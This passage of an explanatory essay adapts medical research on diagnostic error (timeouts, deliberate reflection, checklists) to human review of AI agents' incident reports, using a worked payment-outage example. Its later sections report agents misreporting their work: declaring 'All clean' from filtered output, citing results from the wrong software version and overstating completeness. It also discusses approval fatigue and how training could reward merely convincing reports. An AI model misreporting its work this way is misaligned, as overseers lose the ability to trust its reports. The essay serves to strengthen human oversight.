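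Six months later, the final diagnosis differed from the working one in 11 of the 82 cases (13%). In one, what seemed to be muscular back pain was cancer that had spread. The diagnosis changed about as often when the timeout had led to new actions as when it hadn't, so it is unclear whether the clinicians acted in the cases that needed it. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a benefit. Huang and colleagues also suspect that clinicians answered more often when they already had doubts, although a timeout may be most useful when they are confident.

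O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) measured errors directly in a randomized trial, reported in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. They tested a cognitive forcing function, which is a feature of a procedure or interface that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The mnemonic SLOW prompted doctors to ask whether they were sure, look for what was lacking, consider the opposite and imagine the worst case. After each of ten written cases designed to mislead, doctors in one group had to complete an on-screen checklist based on these prompts before they could continue.

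The doctors with the checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the result is compatible with the checklist helping by up to about half a case in ten. About three-quarters of the people who started the trial did not finish it properly, which left 76 participants, fewer than half the number planned. The checklist group did not take significantly longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts.

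In separate interviews, doctors who worked through the cases aloud liked the mnemonic. Some who kept a wrong diagnosis still added precautions that made their plans safer. A timeout can reduce L, the loss from accepting a wrong report in the stopping rule, without exposing the mistake. An engineer who still believes the agent's report could set an alert for a sudden rise in requests per payment. If the retry loop caused another failure, the engineer would find out within minutes.

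The largest evaluation, *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care* (Garber, Lam and colleagues), studied real patients. It tested a hospital program that combined a five-step timeout, a patient questionnaire and a formula for identifying high-risk patients, all built into the electronic health record. Trained doctors reviewed 339 cases from before the program and 336 from after it began. They estimated that 18.7% of all cases involved a diagnostic error and 10.4% a harmful one. The error rate fell after the program started, but by too little to rule out chance.

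Harmful errors did fall among high-risk patients, which is the most encouraging result in these studies. But the researchers chose to examine this group only after seeing the data, and checking several groups will sometimes turn up an improvement by chance. They also defined high risk partly by events such as death within 90 days, so doctors could not use that definition to decide when to pause. The COVID-19 pandemic changed hospital care during the study. Nobody can tell which of the three parts produced any benefit.

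A timeout can't help if people skip it. Researchers at the University of Michigan offered hospital doctors a bundle of aids for shifts on which they admitted new patients. It included a checklist for a diagnostic pause, privacy screens, noise-canceling headphones, a breathing exercise and an app that suggested further diagnoses. The doctors used each component on at most half of the 44 shifts, and used the checklist on 17 (39%). They listed about two possible diagnoses per patient both before and after they received the bundle. They increased their laboratory tests from 4.7 to 6.1 per patient, but the study did not measure whether this led to better diagnoses. One experienced doctor found the checklist too basic, and another already had a routine.

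### When an overseer should pause

These studies give little reason to add a timeout to every agent report, but a company could use timeouts where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* passes on similar advice for doctors, to slow down when something is unexpected or the risk is high, but notes that slowing down has shown little benefit in trials.

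Timeouts take time, so the choice of trigger matters. The company in the earlier example receives 200 reports a month, six of them wrong, and loses 40 hours whenever it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a timeout takes 20 minutes, about as long as the trainees needed for their card, and a set of triggers picks out 20 reports, including four of the six wrong ones.

| Timeouts on | Time spent | Wrong reports covered | Share of these that timeouts must expose to break even |
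|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 reports | 67 hours | 6 | 28% |
| The 20 triggered reports | 7 hours | 4 | 4% |

If the timeouts exposed half of the wrong reports they covered, pausing on every report would save a net 53 hours, and pausing only on the triggered reports would save a net 73. The second policy would still let two wrong reports through without a pause, but it is safer if timeouts work poorly, as the medical trials suggest they might.

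An irreversible fix is the clearest reason to pause, because it makes L large. The payment agent could raise the connection limit at 2:10 a.m. without waiting for anyone, since an engineer can lower it again in seconds. If it had instead attributed the failure to a full disk and proposed deleting old payment records, a person would need to reconsider the diagnosis before the agent acted. Some fixes also destroy evidence. Restarting a service can erase the information in its memory that would have shown what went wrong, so the agent should save it first.

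A recurring failure most closely matches Huang and colleagues' trigger. Suppose the timeouts return three nights later, and the agent raises the limit from 200 to 400 with a report as confident as the first. The recurrence should lower p, the chance that the agent's explanation is right. The trigger should be the service failing again, whatever cause the agent names. Otherwise, an agent that gives a different explanation each time would never set it off. A recurrence does not prove the explanation wrong. All of the patients in Huang and colleagues' study had come back, yet 87% of the working diagnoses still stood six months later.

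An engineer should also pause when nobody can reproduce the failure from its supposed cause. The engineer could run a copy of the service with the old limit of 100 connections and the normal number of payments. If the timeouts don't return, the agent's explanation is at least incomplete. A failed attempt doesn't rule the cause out, because some faults appear only when several rare events coincide. The engineer can record the cause as unconfirmed, so that a colleague doesn't later count the incident as a capacity problem, and add logging for the next failure.

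Automatic triggers have an advantage over relying on the overseer's own doubt. In Staal and colleagues' experiment, trainees wanted to consult other resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. The caution that follows a visible failure may also fade quickly.

If Norman is right, an engineer who has never heard of a retry loop will gain little from a twenty-minute timeout alone with the agent's report. The form could show recent releases and the past week's request figures, or require a short conversation with someone who knows the service. Doctors in the Michigan pilot valued being able to talk to colleagues, and most of those interviewed found the screens and headphones unhelpful.

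### Approval fatigue

Many agents already interrupt people by asking for permission before running a command or changing a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users who get many such requests can stop paying close attention and approve one after another, a problem known as approval fatigue. Because they still click to approve each request, the company's records show that a person reviewed every step.

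Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on earlier research and users' accounts, and they do not measure how often people approve without reading. The medical trials suggest the risk is real. Clinicians left 39% of Huang and colleagues' prompts unanswered, although they received only about six each and were paid to take part. An engineer who supervises several agents could receive that many requests in an hour.

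The stopping rule doesn't account for fatigue, because it treats each check separately. If each additional prompt makes the engineer read the others less carefully, it takes time to answer and also lowers d, the chance of catching a mistake, for the others. A company might therefore catch more mistakes by removing most of its prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act without approval, grouping related actions so a person can review them together, and leaving checks that need no judgment to software. For high-stakes decisions, they propose questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?", which a person can't answer with a single click. Such questions would also become routine if they appeared fifty times a day.

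Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers count approvals from tired overseers as a sign of good work, training could push agents even harder toward writing convincing reports. They present no experiment showing this.

A company can look for signs of fatigue in its own records. Engineers may be losing attention if they spend less time on each review while approving as many as before, or if they review complicated actions as quickly as simple ones. The company can test this more directly by planting known errors in some reports and counting how many the engineers catch. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that both methods involve watching employees closely, and that people may start working to improve the measurements instead of the reviews.

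The company could also use planted errors to test whether timeouts help engineers catch wrong explanations, a question most of the hospital pilots left open. It could write reports with plausible but wrong explanations, mix them with correct ones, and require a timeout for a randomly chosen half of the set. It would then know whether engineers who paused found more of the wrong explanations, how many correct ones they rejected, and how much time they spent.

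## Forced alternatives: having to name another cause

A rule of forced alternatives requires a person to state and test at least one rival explanation before accepting a conclusion. If engineers only have to pause, they may spend the extra time on the evidence the agent chose. If they have to suggest what else could have filled 100 database connections, they need other evidence, such as the night's payment figures or the list of recent releases. Doctors can do something similar by writing out a differential diagnosis or imagining the worst case. UCSF's primer also suggests going through a list of diseases they must not miss in a patient with those symptoms.

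### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) credit Francis Bacon with first noticing that people overlook possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Lord and colleagues tried to correct this in two experiments with 150 participants. One concerned new evidence on social issues, which people tend to interpret in favor of the view they already hold. The other concerned impressions of someone's personality, which people tend to test by looking for signs that they are right.

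The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite possibility, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made it more noticeable. This reduced bias more than asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A request to be fair may do little because it doesn't tell people what to do differently, and most of them probably already think they are being fair.

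Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) propose that a suggested value makes people recall knowledge that fits it, and that asking them why the value is wrong makes them recall knowledge that doesn't. In their first study, a suggested value had less effect on experts who had listed arguments against it. This agrees with Koehler's view that explaining a hypothesis makes people frame the whole problem in its terms.

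### When listing alternatives backfires

Asking for many alternatives can have the opposite effect. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were told who had won, and some of those then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have considered the actual outcome if they had not known it.

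| What the students knew and did | Average estimate for the winning side |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew who won, had to list two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew who won, had to list ten alternatives | 68% |

The students who had to list ten alternatives wrote almost nine on average, and they became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They also found the task much harder than those who had to list two did. Sanna and colleagues think that people take this difficulty as a sign that there probably aren't many alternatives.

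*Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a later pair of studies, found that the backfire disappeared when participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

An engineer who has to list ten possible causes of the timeouts may run out after four and decide that the agent must be right. A form that asks for one or two avoids this, but doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the small drop from 58% to 54% could be due to chance. The engineer can also check whether an alternative happened, whereas the students could only imagine alternatives.

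### Structured reflection, step by step

In medicine, Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed the most thoroughly tested version of the method, which they call deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning* (2022), set out these steps:

1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
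4. List the findings that should be there if the diagnosis were correct, but are not.
5. Name another diagnosis to consider if the first is wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. Do the same for any further alternatives.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

In one example, a 48-year-old former smoker had sudden attacks of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness during physical effort. A fourth-year medical student first suggested asthma. The wheezing and the recovery after each attack supported this, but the patient's age and lack of allergies counted against it, and the student would have expected a patient with asthma to take longer to breathe out. The student then worked through a chronic lung disease and a blood clot in the lung, and ranked asthma first, the clot second and the chronic disease third.

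The fourth step makes the doctor work out what the diagnosis predicts and compare that with the patient's actual findings. It is the step people are most likely to skip on their own, because a missing finding is easy to overlook.

The order of the steps also seems to matter, because a list of facts is easier to use when there is a specific explanation to test. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) reviews experiments in which students listed all the features of a case before suggesting any diagnosis. This was no more accurate than diagnosing by resemblance to earlier cases, and the students noted more features that pointed to wrong diagnoses. Students who read heart traces did better when they made a quick diagnosis first and then checked it against the features.

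### Where reflection helped and where it did not

In one experiment, trainee doctors and medical students diagnosed some cases intuitively and others with a reflection procedure. Reflection raised the trainee doctors' accuracy by more than 35% on complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. With reflection, the students did better on simple cases and worse on complex ones. Mamede and Schmidt conclude that reflection helps when a case is hard enough to cause mistakes but still within the person's knowledge. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute over bias and missing knowledge, because the procedure corrected mistakes only in people who knew enough to recognize them.

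*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), by Mamede and other colleagues, also tested whether reflection could undo a known source of error. First, 36 trainees evaluated the diagnoses in six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. Second-year trainees scored 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alikes and 2.19 on the other new cases. When they diagnosed the look-alikes again using reflection, their score rose to 2.03. The resemblance had not misled first-year trainees, but reflection still raised their score on the look-alikes from 2.03 to 2.31, so its benefit was not limited to correcting the bias.

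In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 trainee doctors read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, their average accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one. Reflection brought their accuracy back to normal. An engineer who dealt with a full connection pool last week may make a similar mistake when an AI agent reports another one.

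In both experiments, the trainees saw the look-alike cases again when they reflected, so the second look could explain part of the gain. Mamede and Schmidt cite a study in which simply going through a case again helped as much as the full procedure. Other second looks have helped much less, including the one in which trainees left most of their mistakes unchanged.

In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) had 61 final-year medical students diagnose skin diseases. After a first diagnosis, one group reflected and the other spent the time on an unrelated activity. Final accuracy was 49.7% with reflection and 38.4% without. Average confidence was 64% with reflection and 59% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The students who reflected were still overconfident, so an engineer's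 confidence after such reflection is still a poor reason to stop searching.

Other experiments found no benefit. In the largest, Ilgen and colleagues had almost 400 clinicians list the three most likely diagnoses for each case and then the features for and against each one. Mamede and Schmidt reply that this reverses an essential part of the procedure, in which clinicians think of a second diagnosis because the evidence doesn't fit the first. Ilgen's clinicians chose all three before examining the evidence closely. This explanation is plausible, but Mamede and Schmidt offered it after the result was known. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, neither a short nor a long version of guided reflection improved on first impressions.

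Reviews that combine many experiments find a modest benefit. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) estimated an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.52. If this is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, the average person who reflects would do better than about 65% of those who don't. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal et al., 2022) combined 26 studies of a wider range of tools and found small improvements.

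Much of the research on deliberate reflection comes from Mamede and Schmidt's group, and it used written cases that already contained every fact needed for the diagnosis. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well the procedure works when doctors have to collect the facts themselves, as an engineer does. In one experiment, physicians who reconsidered a diagnosis made on a heart simulator improved if they could examine the simulator again, but not if they had to rely on memory. This suggests that an engineer should have the logs open while filling in the form.

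Teaching people the procedure may not be enough to get them to use it. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) had 28 trainee general practitioners study worked examples and explain the method on video. One to three weeks later, without a prompt, they did not diagnose new cases significantly better than 28 trainees who had only practiced on cases. The two groups also devoted a similar share of their thoughts to contrary evidence and alternatives (31% and 29%). Training can have some effect, since the students in *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024) reasoned more reflectively on later cases. But a company that wants engineers to consider a rival cause would still do better to ask for one on the form.

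### The payment failure, worked through

The engineer can start with the agent's explanation as the first diagnosis. Two facts support it: the service was using all 100 connections, and the timeouts ended after the agent raised the limit. But the same limit had handled heavier daytime traffic for months, which counts against it. Next, the engineer asks what else should be true if 100 connections had become too few. There should have been unusually many payments that night, but the number was normal.

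If the number of payments was normal, either each payment used more connections than before or each request held its connection for longer. To check the first, the engineer looks up the number of requests per payment and finds that it is many times higher than the week before. The engineer then finds the new retry loop in the list of releases. To check the second, the engineer looks at the database's response times and finds that responses were slow for a few minutes.

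The engineer now repeats the steps for the retry loop. The date of the release and the number of requests per payment support it. The new version had run for hours without trouble, but the loop could still be the cause because it resends requests only when answers are slow. If it caused the failure, the database should have slowed down just before the timeouts, and it did. A slow database without a retry loop would not explain the extra requests. The engineer ranks the loop first, the slow database alone second and the connection limit third.

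The engineer can already use the number of requests per payment to tell whether the loop or the limit was the cause. If the limit was merely too low, that number should have stayed the same until the timeouts began. If customers might have resent payments themselves, or the figures were incomplete, the engineer could test a copy of the service by sending it the normal number of payments while slowing its database for a few minutes.

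| Version and connection limit | Prediction if the limit is too low for normal traffic | Prediction if the retry loop fills the connections |
|---|---|---|
| Old version without the loop, limit of 100 | Timeouts | No timeouts |
| New version with the loop, limit of 100 | Timeouts | Timeouts |
| New version with the loop, limit of 200 | No timeouts | No timeouts if the slowdown is short |

The engineer can tell the two causes apart only by running the old version. They also need to run the new version at the old limit to check that the copy reproduces the failure. The last row matches the agent's repair, which would have worked under either explanation. If the old version timed out, the engineer would have to run it again at normal database speed, since the slowdown alone could be responsible.

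Requiring this work for every report would be excessive. An editorial on the 2010 experiment, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), warned that reflection takes time and that doctors must use it selectively. The lack of any benefit on simple cases also supports selective use. A company could require a rival cause under the same conditions as a timeout, such as a repeated failure or an irreversible repair, and accept routine reports without one.

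### Who should supply the rival cause?

In most of the medical experiments, people thought of the alternatives themselves. This makes them examine the evidence, but they can't name a cause they have never heard of. In *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence*, Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues (2014) found that students learned more when the researchers named the diagnoses to consider, or showed them a correct example, than when they reflected unaided. The researchers knew the right diagnosis and could make sure it was on the list, but an agent that supplies alternatives can't guarantee that its list includes the actual cause.

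Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, tested how well AI agents could identify the causes of 12 past software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. A single agent received each failure report and the truck's recording, and had to give exactly three hypotheses about the cause, in order of likelihood. The researchers compared the parts of the code it identified with those that engineers had changed to fix the fault. The agent's first hypothesis pointed to a correct file in six cases, and at least one of its three did so in eight. Its second hypothesis matched part of the fix more often than its first, so an overseer who read only the first would have missed useful leads.

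But three hypotheses can all rest on the same idea. In one case, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported the failure had noticed the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the agent's hypotheses followed this theory and treated the stop as a braking problem. In fact, the extra speed had switched off the software's search for terrain the truck must not enter.

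The researchers also tested a system of several agents built on the same model. It first separated the reporter's observations from the cause the reporter suspected. One agent received the suspected cause and had to look for evidence for and against it. The others received only the observations and investigated with different methods, such as tracing the code or working backward from the failure to possible causes. For every hypothesis, the agents had to give counterevidence or state that they had found none. The system then merged similar hypotheses and ranked them, giving extra weight to those that several agents had reached independently.

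This system named a correct file among its top three hypotheses in ten of 12 cases, compared with eight for the single agent. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The system's median cost per failure was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. In the ramp case, only one agent found the real cause, so the system ranked it third. That agent had never seen the reporter's theory. In another case, the reporter had the right idea, and only the agent assigned to check it produced the correct explanation, which the system would have missed if it had discarded the reporter's suspicion.

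Agreement among agents can help investigators decide which hypothesis to check first, but a low rank is a poor reason to ignore one. The agents may agree because they share a mistake, as the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues often did. Those models agreed wrongly on about 76 of 100 tasks when they made their predictions in advance, and on about 27 when they were told to look for bugs in finished work. The instructions to look for bugs also improved their calibration.

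A second agent can also argue for a rival cause while the first defends its own, and a person then decides between them. AI researchers call this debate and have tested it mainly on reading comprehension. In these tests, two debaters who can see a long text defend different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the text chooses one.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after questioning a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without help.

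An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people one written argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. The arguments did not improve their accuracy, but selected passages from the text did. If the same holds for diagnosing failures, an engineer would gain more from the log entries that two agents cite than from the agents' arguments.

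In these debates, one of the two answers was always correct. If the payment agent defended the connection limit and a second agent argued for a rush of customers, both could be wrong, and the engineer could judge the debate well and still choose a wrong cause. The engineer therefore needs to be able to reject both. The debates also tested people's judgment of a text. Neither the debates nor the truck study measured whether engineers find the cause of a failure more often when agents supply rival explanations.

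### Weak rivals

An agent could satisfy the rule by listing causes that are easy to dismiss. The payment agent might add that it had considered an outside attack and a failed disk and found no sign of either. This would be true, but the engineer might take it as evidence of a thorough search. The agent could do this without intending to mislead, because training could reward the appearance of a search if raters preferred reports that mentioned alternatives.

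None of these experiments tested whether weak alternatives make people more confident in the first answer, but Sanna and colleagues' result makes it plausible. Their students seem to have concluded from a difficult search that few alternatives existed. An engineer who sees an agent reject every alternative might conclude the same with even less effort. If Koehler is right, a serious alternative should have the opposite effect, because the engineer would have to imagine how it could have caused the failure.

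The engineer can protect against this by asking which record would look different if the rival explanation were true, and opening that record instead of relying on the agent's dismissal. Rivals that predict the same records as the agent's explanation should count as versions of it, like the three braking theories in the truck case. A company could also have a separate agent propose rivals from the symptoms alone, before it sees the first agent's conclusion. The description of the symptoms must include every observation. The agent that solved the ramp case, for example, needed to know about the brief excess speed.

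Ranking the hypotheses is a separate problem. Seegers and colleagues had a separate agent score the hypotheses instead of letting the agents score their own. Two engineers who knew the real repairs judged the results. The ranking put correct hypotheses first more often than a random order would have, according to the first engineer's judgments but not the second's. The engineers also disagreed about what counted as correct. The first accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine cases, and the second did so in four.

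The company can check whether an agent's alternatives are useful by taking failures whose cause it later established and counting how often one of the alternatives was right when the agent's first answer was wrong. In the truck study, the single agent's first hypothesis missed the correct file in six cases, and one of its other two hypotheses named the correct file in two of those six. If an agent's alternatives almost never include the real cause, the company's engineers should stop reading them and look for alternatives elsewhere.

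## Checklists for the person reading the report

An engineer may be unable to think of another cause, and an agent's list may leave out the real one. A checklist is a third source of possible causes, written in advance by people who know the common mistakes. Airline pilots have used checklists routinely since 1935, when a Boeing bomber crashed because the pilot had not released a lock on the controls. Deaths from surgery fell by half after an international project introduced a 19-item checklist in operating rooms.

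### Three kinds of checklist

*Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) describes three kinds of checklist for diagnosis. A general checklist gives steps for reaching any diagnosis. A list of causes covers one symptom, such as a fast heartbeat, and marks the causes that are dangerous or that doctors often miss. A list of pitfalls covers one disease or injury and warns of specific mistakes.

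| Kind | One line from the medical version | A possible line for the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| General checklist | "Obtain your own complete medical history" | Read the logs yourself |
| List of causes (fast heartbeat) | "Pulmonary embolus", marked as dangerous and often missed | Timeouts: a new release that sends more requests |
| List of pitfalls (ankle injury) | "Missed Achilles tendon rupture" | Full connection pool: something may be sending extra requests |

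Ely and colleagues had used these lists in their own practices but had not formally tested them. In one case, a 90-year-old woman was still short of breath after treatment for a lung disease. Going through the list of causes prompted a test that led doctors to find blood clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues report that many other reviews of a list changed nothing, and many led to further tests with negative results. They also warn that a checklist could falsely reassure doctors.

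Checklists may be less useful for diagnosis than for flying. Pilots check visible actions, read the list aloud as a team and have an obvious time to do it, before takeoff. Doctors usually diagnose alone and in silence, sometimes over months. An engineer reading an agent's report also works alone, but has an obvious time to use a checklist, just before closing the ticket.

### A trial with 100 patients

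*Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of studies from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, includes only one trial with real patients, by Ely and Graber (2015). They randomly assigned 14 physicians to work as usual or to use checklists of causes. After examining a patient, each physician in the checklist group read aloud the list for that patient's symptom. The lists contained 22 causes on average, and reading one took 80 seconds.

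A month later, the researchers compared the original diagnoses with what had happened to the 100 patients and found 17 errors. The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with a checklist and 17.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reading the checklist directly explains only about 2 of the 6.6 percentage points between the groups. It led a physician to correct a wrong diagnosis for one of 53 patients, whose swollen legs came from medication, not failing kidneys. Physicians who knew they were about to read a list may have thought harder beforehand, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

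The lists made physicians consider more causes, 6.5 per patient compared with 3.4 in the other group. They prompted an extra test for only one patient, so they did not lead to the widespread needless testing that had been feared.

A trial of this size can detect an effect that shows up in most patients, such as a change in the number of causes a physician considers. It can't reliably detect a change in something that happens to only 17 patients. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 230 patients in each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. Their result is therefore compatible with the checklist doing nothing or preventing half of all errors.

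Small trials can also produce impressive results by chance. Among the emergency physicians, the error rate was 19.1% with a checklist and 45.0% without, a statistically significant difference. But this group had three physicians with a checklist and two without, and the researchers singled it out after the trial.

### Checklists that direct attention to the evidence

In 2022, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues reviewed 25 checklists in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*. Fourteen studies had measured whether a checklist improved diagnoses. Seven found an improvement, six found none, and one had mixed results.

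The reviewers also sorted the checklists by content. Some listed tasks for doctors to carry out, such as calculating the heart rate from a tracing, and five of the seven studies of these found an improvement. Others guided doctors' thinking, for example with lists of possible diagnoses or questions about biases. Four of the ten studies of these found an improvement, counting the one with mixed results.

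This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes so few studies that the difference could be due to chance. Three of the studies appear in both groups because their checklists did both things. Matthew Sibbald was the lead author of four of the five successful studies of task checklists, and three of those four concerned heart tracings. Study design may also matter. Four of the five studies that compared people's diagnoses before and after they used a checklist found an improvement, but only two of the six randomized trials did. In a before-and-after study, some of the gain may come from looking at a case again. Al-Khafaji and colleagues call their categories subjective and their findings preliminary.

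The experiments on heart tracings do suggest how a task checklist can help. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 trainee heart specialists interpreted 12 tracings and then checked their own interpretations. For half of the tracings, the instructions just told them to check, while for the other half they had to check six features in turn, including the rate and rhythm.

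The trainees corrected 0.27 errors per tracing with the checklist and 0.04 without it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at more of the tracing with the checklist and spent 32 seconds on it instead of 21. The extra time alone might explain the benefit. The trainees had made about 1.5 errors per tracing, so most errors remained even with the checklist.

Checklists seem to help even experienced people. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, 15 experts interpreted 18 tracings, and AHRQ reports an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014) found that doctors at every level could correct errors with a checklist, and that beginners gained the most.

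However, two later trials found no clear benefit. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019), Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues gave 61 trainees 20 ECGs, half of them designed to mislead. Neither a checklist about biases nor one about ECG features significantly reduced errors, even on the misleading ECGs.

Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists and of Extent of Clinical Experience*, had 31 pediatricians read ten children's heart tracings, some with signs of a risk of sudden death. Those with a ten-item checklist detected 72.5% of the dangerous abnormalities, while those without one detected 79.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a short checklist can't make up for missing expertise and may draw attention away from whatever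 it leaves out.

### When the right cause is not on the list

This last risk is clearest with lists of causes. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), 90 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath and could order up to 30 tests for each. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, with a warning that it might be incomplete. The list included the correct diagnosis for three of the patients and omitted it for the other three.

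| What the students had | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 | 24 |
| Instruction to write down possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 22 |
| List that included the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 23 |
| List that left it out | 43% | 68 | 23 |

The drop from 49% to 43% could be due to chance, but chance can't reasonably explain the rise to 75%. If both figures were correct, a list would improve accuracy overall as long as it contained the right answer at least about one time in five. Students were more confident with a list whether or not it contained the right answer, and they did not order more tests. They may have used the lists mainly to choose among explanations for evidence they would have collected anyway.

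AHRQ describes an earlier experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, in which a list of causes helped medical students with difficult cases but a general checklist about biases did not. On easy cases, checklists lowered accuracy.

A software company could list the causes of its past timeouts and mark the ones its engineers had missed. The retry loop would be on the list only if a similar loop had caused trouble before or someone had anticipated the problem. If nothing on the list fits, an engineer should therefore ask a colleague rather than settle for the closest match.

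### Four questions for a failure report

Sibbald and colleagues think checklists suit tasks where it's known in advance what to check, such as reading a heart tracing, but not open-ended ones, such as finding out why a patient is tired. Finding the cause of a software failure is usually open-ended, but checking a report about the cause is less so, because such reports tend to go wrong in a few known ways.

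Yang and colleagues identified eleven kinds of false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to making. They also suggested questions for reviewers but have not tested them. The following proposed checklist, which is also untested, adapts their findings to failure reports.

1. Did the agent run the check it cites, and what was the full result?
2. Which version of the software does the result come from?
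3. What did the agent leave unexamined?
4. Does the failure come back when someone undoes the fix?

**Was the check run?** In 13 of the 339 claims, the agent was wrong about whether or when it had done something, or about what an action had changed. In another 21, it misreported the outcome of a check. One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left one line, showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. A reader who asked only whether the tool ran would have accepted this report, so this item also includes reading the full output.

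**Which version does the claim describe?** In twelve claims, agents credited work or results to the wrong version. In one case, an agent sent out a repair and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version and the new one had not started. In another, the agent said its repair was in a set of changes that a colleague could review, but the project had accepted that set more than an hour before the repair existed.

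**What is unexamined?** Agents overstated how complete or correct their work was in 110 claims, and in 56 they treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it had to run in. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. The plug-in froze the next time the user tried it. The test result was genuine, but the agent had not tried the plug-in in the real program.

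**Does undoing the fix bring the failure back?** In 25 claims, the agent presented a cause as established without having isolated it. A repair can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. In the case of the silent application, a later workaround succeeded by bypassing a whole section of the audio system, but this didn't show which component in that section was at fault.

On the fourth question, if the failure returns after you undo the fix, the fix makes a difference, but the agent may still be wrong about why. Undoing it on a copy of the service is safer, and sometimes undoing a fix would do too much harm to be worth it.

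An engineer can tick four boxes without looking at anything. The form could instead require a version number, a link to the full output and the name of at least one record the agent did not open. An engineer who doesn't already know these facts would have to look them up.

### The checklist applied to the payment service

The agent's report passes the first question because the transcript shows that the agent read the logs, and the complete logs confirm that the service was using all 100 connections. But the cause given in the report is still wrong, and an engineer who stopped checking here would accept it.

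To answer the second question, the engineer must find out which version was running at 2:10 a.m. The release list shows that this version went live only the day before, so an earlier version was running during the months when the old limit handled heavier traffic. That gives the engineer a reason to look at what changed, and the release notes mention the retry loop.

The third question also leads the engineer to the extra requests. The transcript shows no sign that the agent looked at the number of payments, the requests per payment or the database's response times, so the engineer checks these figures.

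For the fourth question, the engineer restores the old limit on a copy of the service. With normal traffic and normal database speed, the timeouts don't return, so the limit alone did not cause them.

Answering the first three questions might take fifteen minutes. If 95% of the agent's reports are right and a wrong one wastes 40 hours, the questions save at least as much time as they take if they expose at least one in eight wrong reports. Testing a copy takes much longer, so the engineer could save it for cases where the earlier answers raise doubts or a mistake would have serious consequences.

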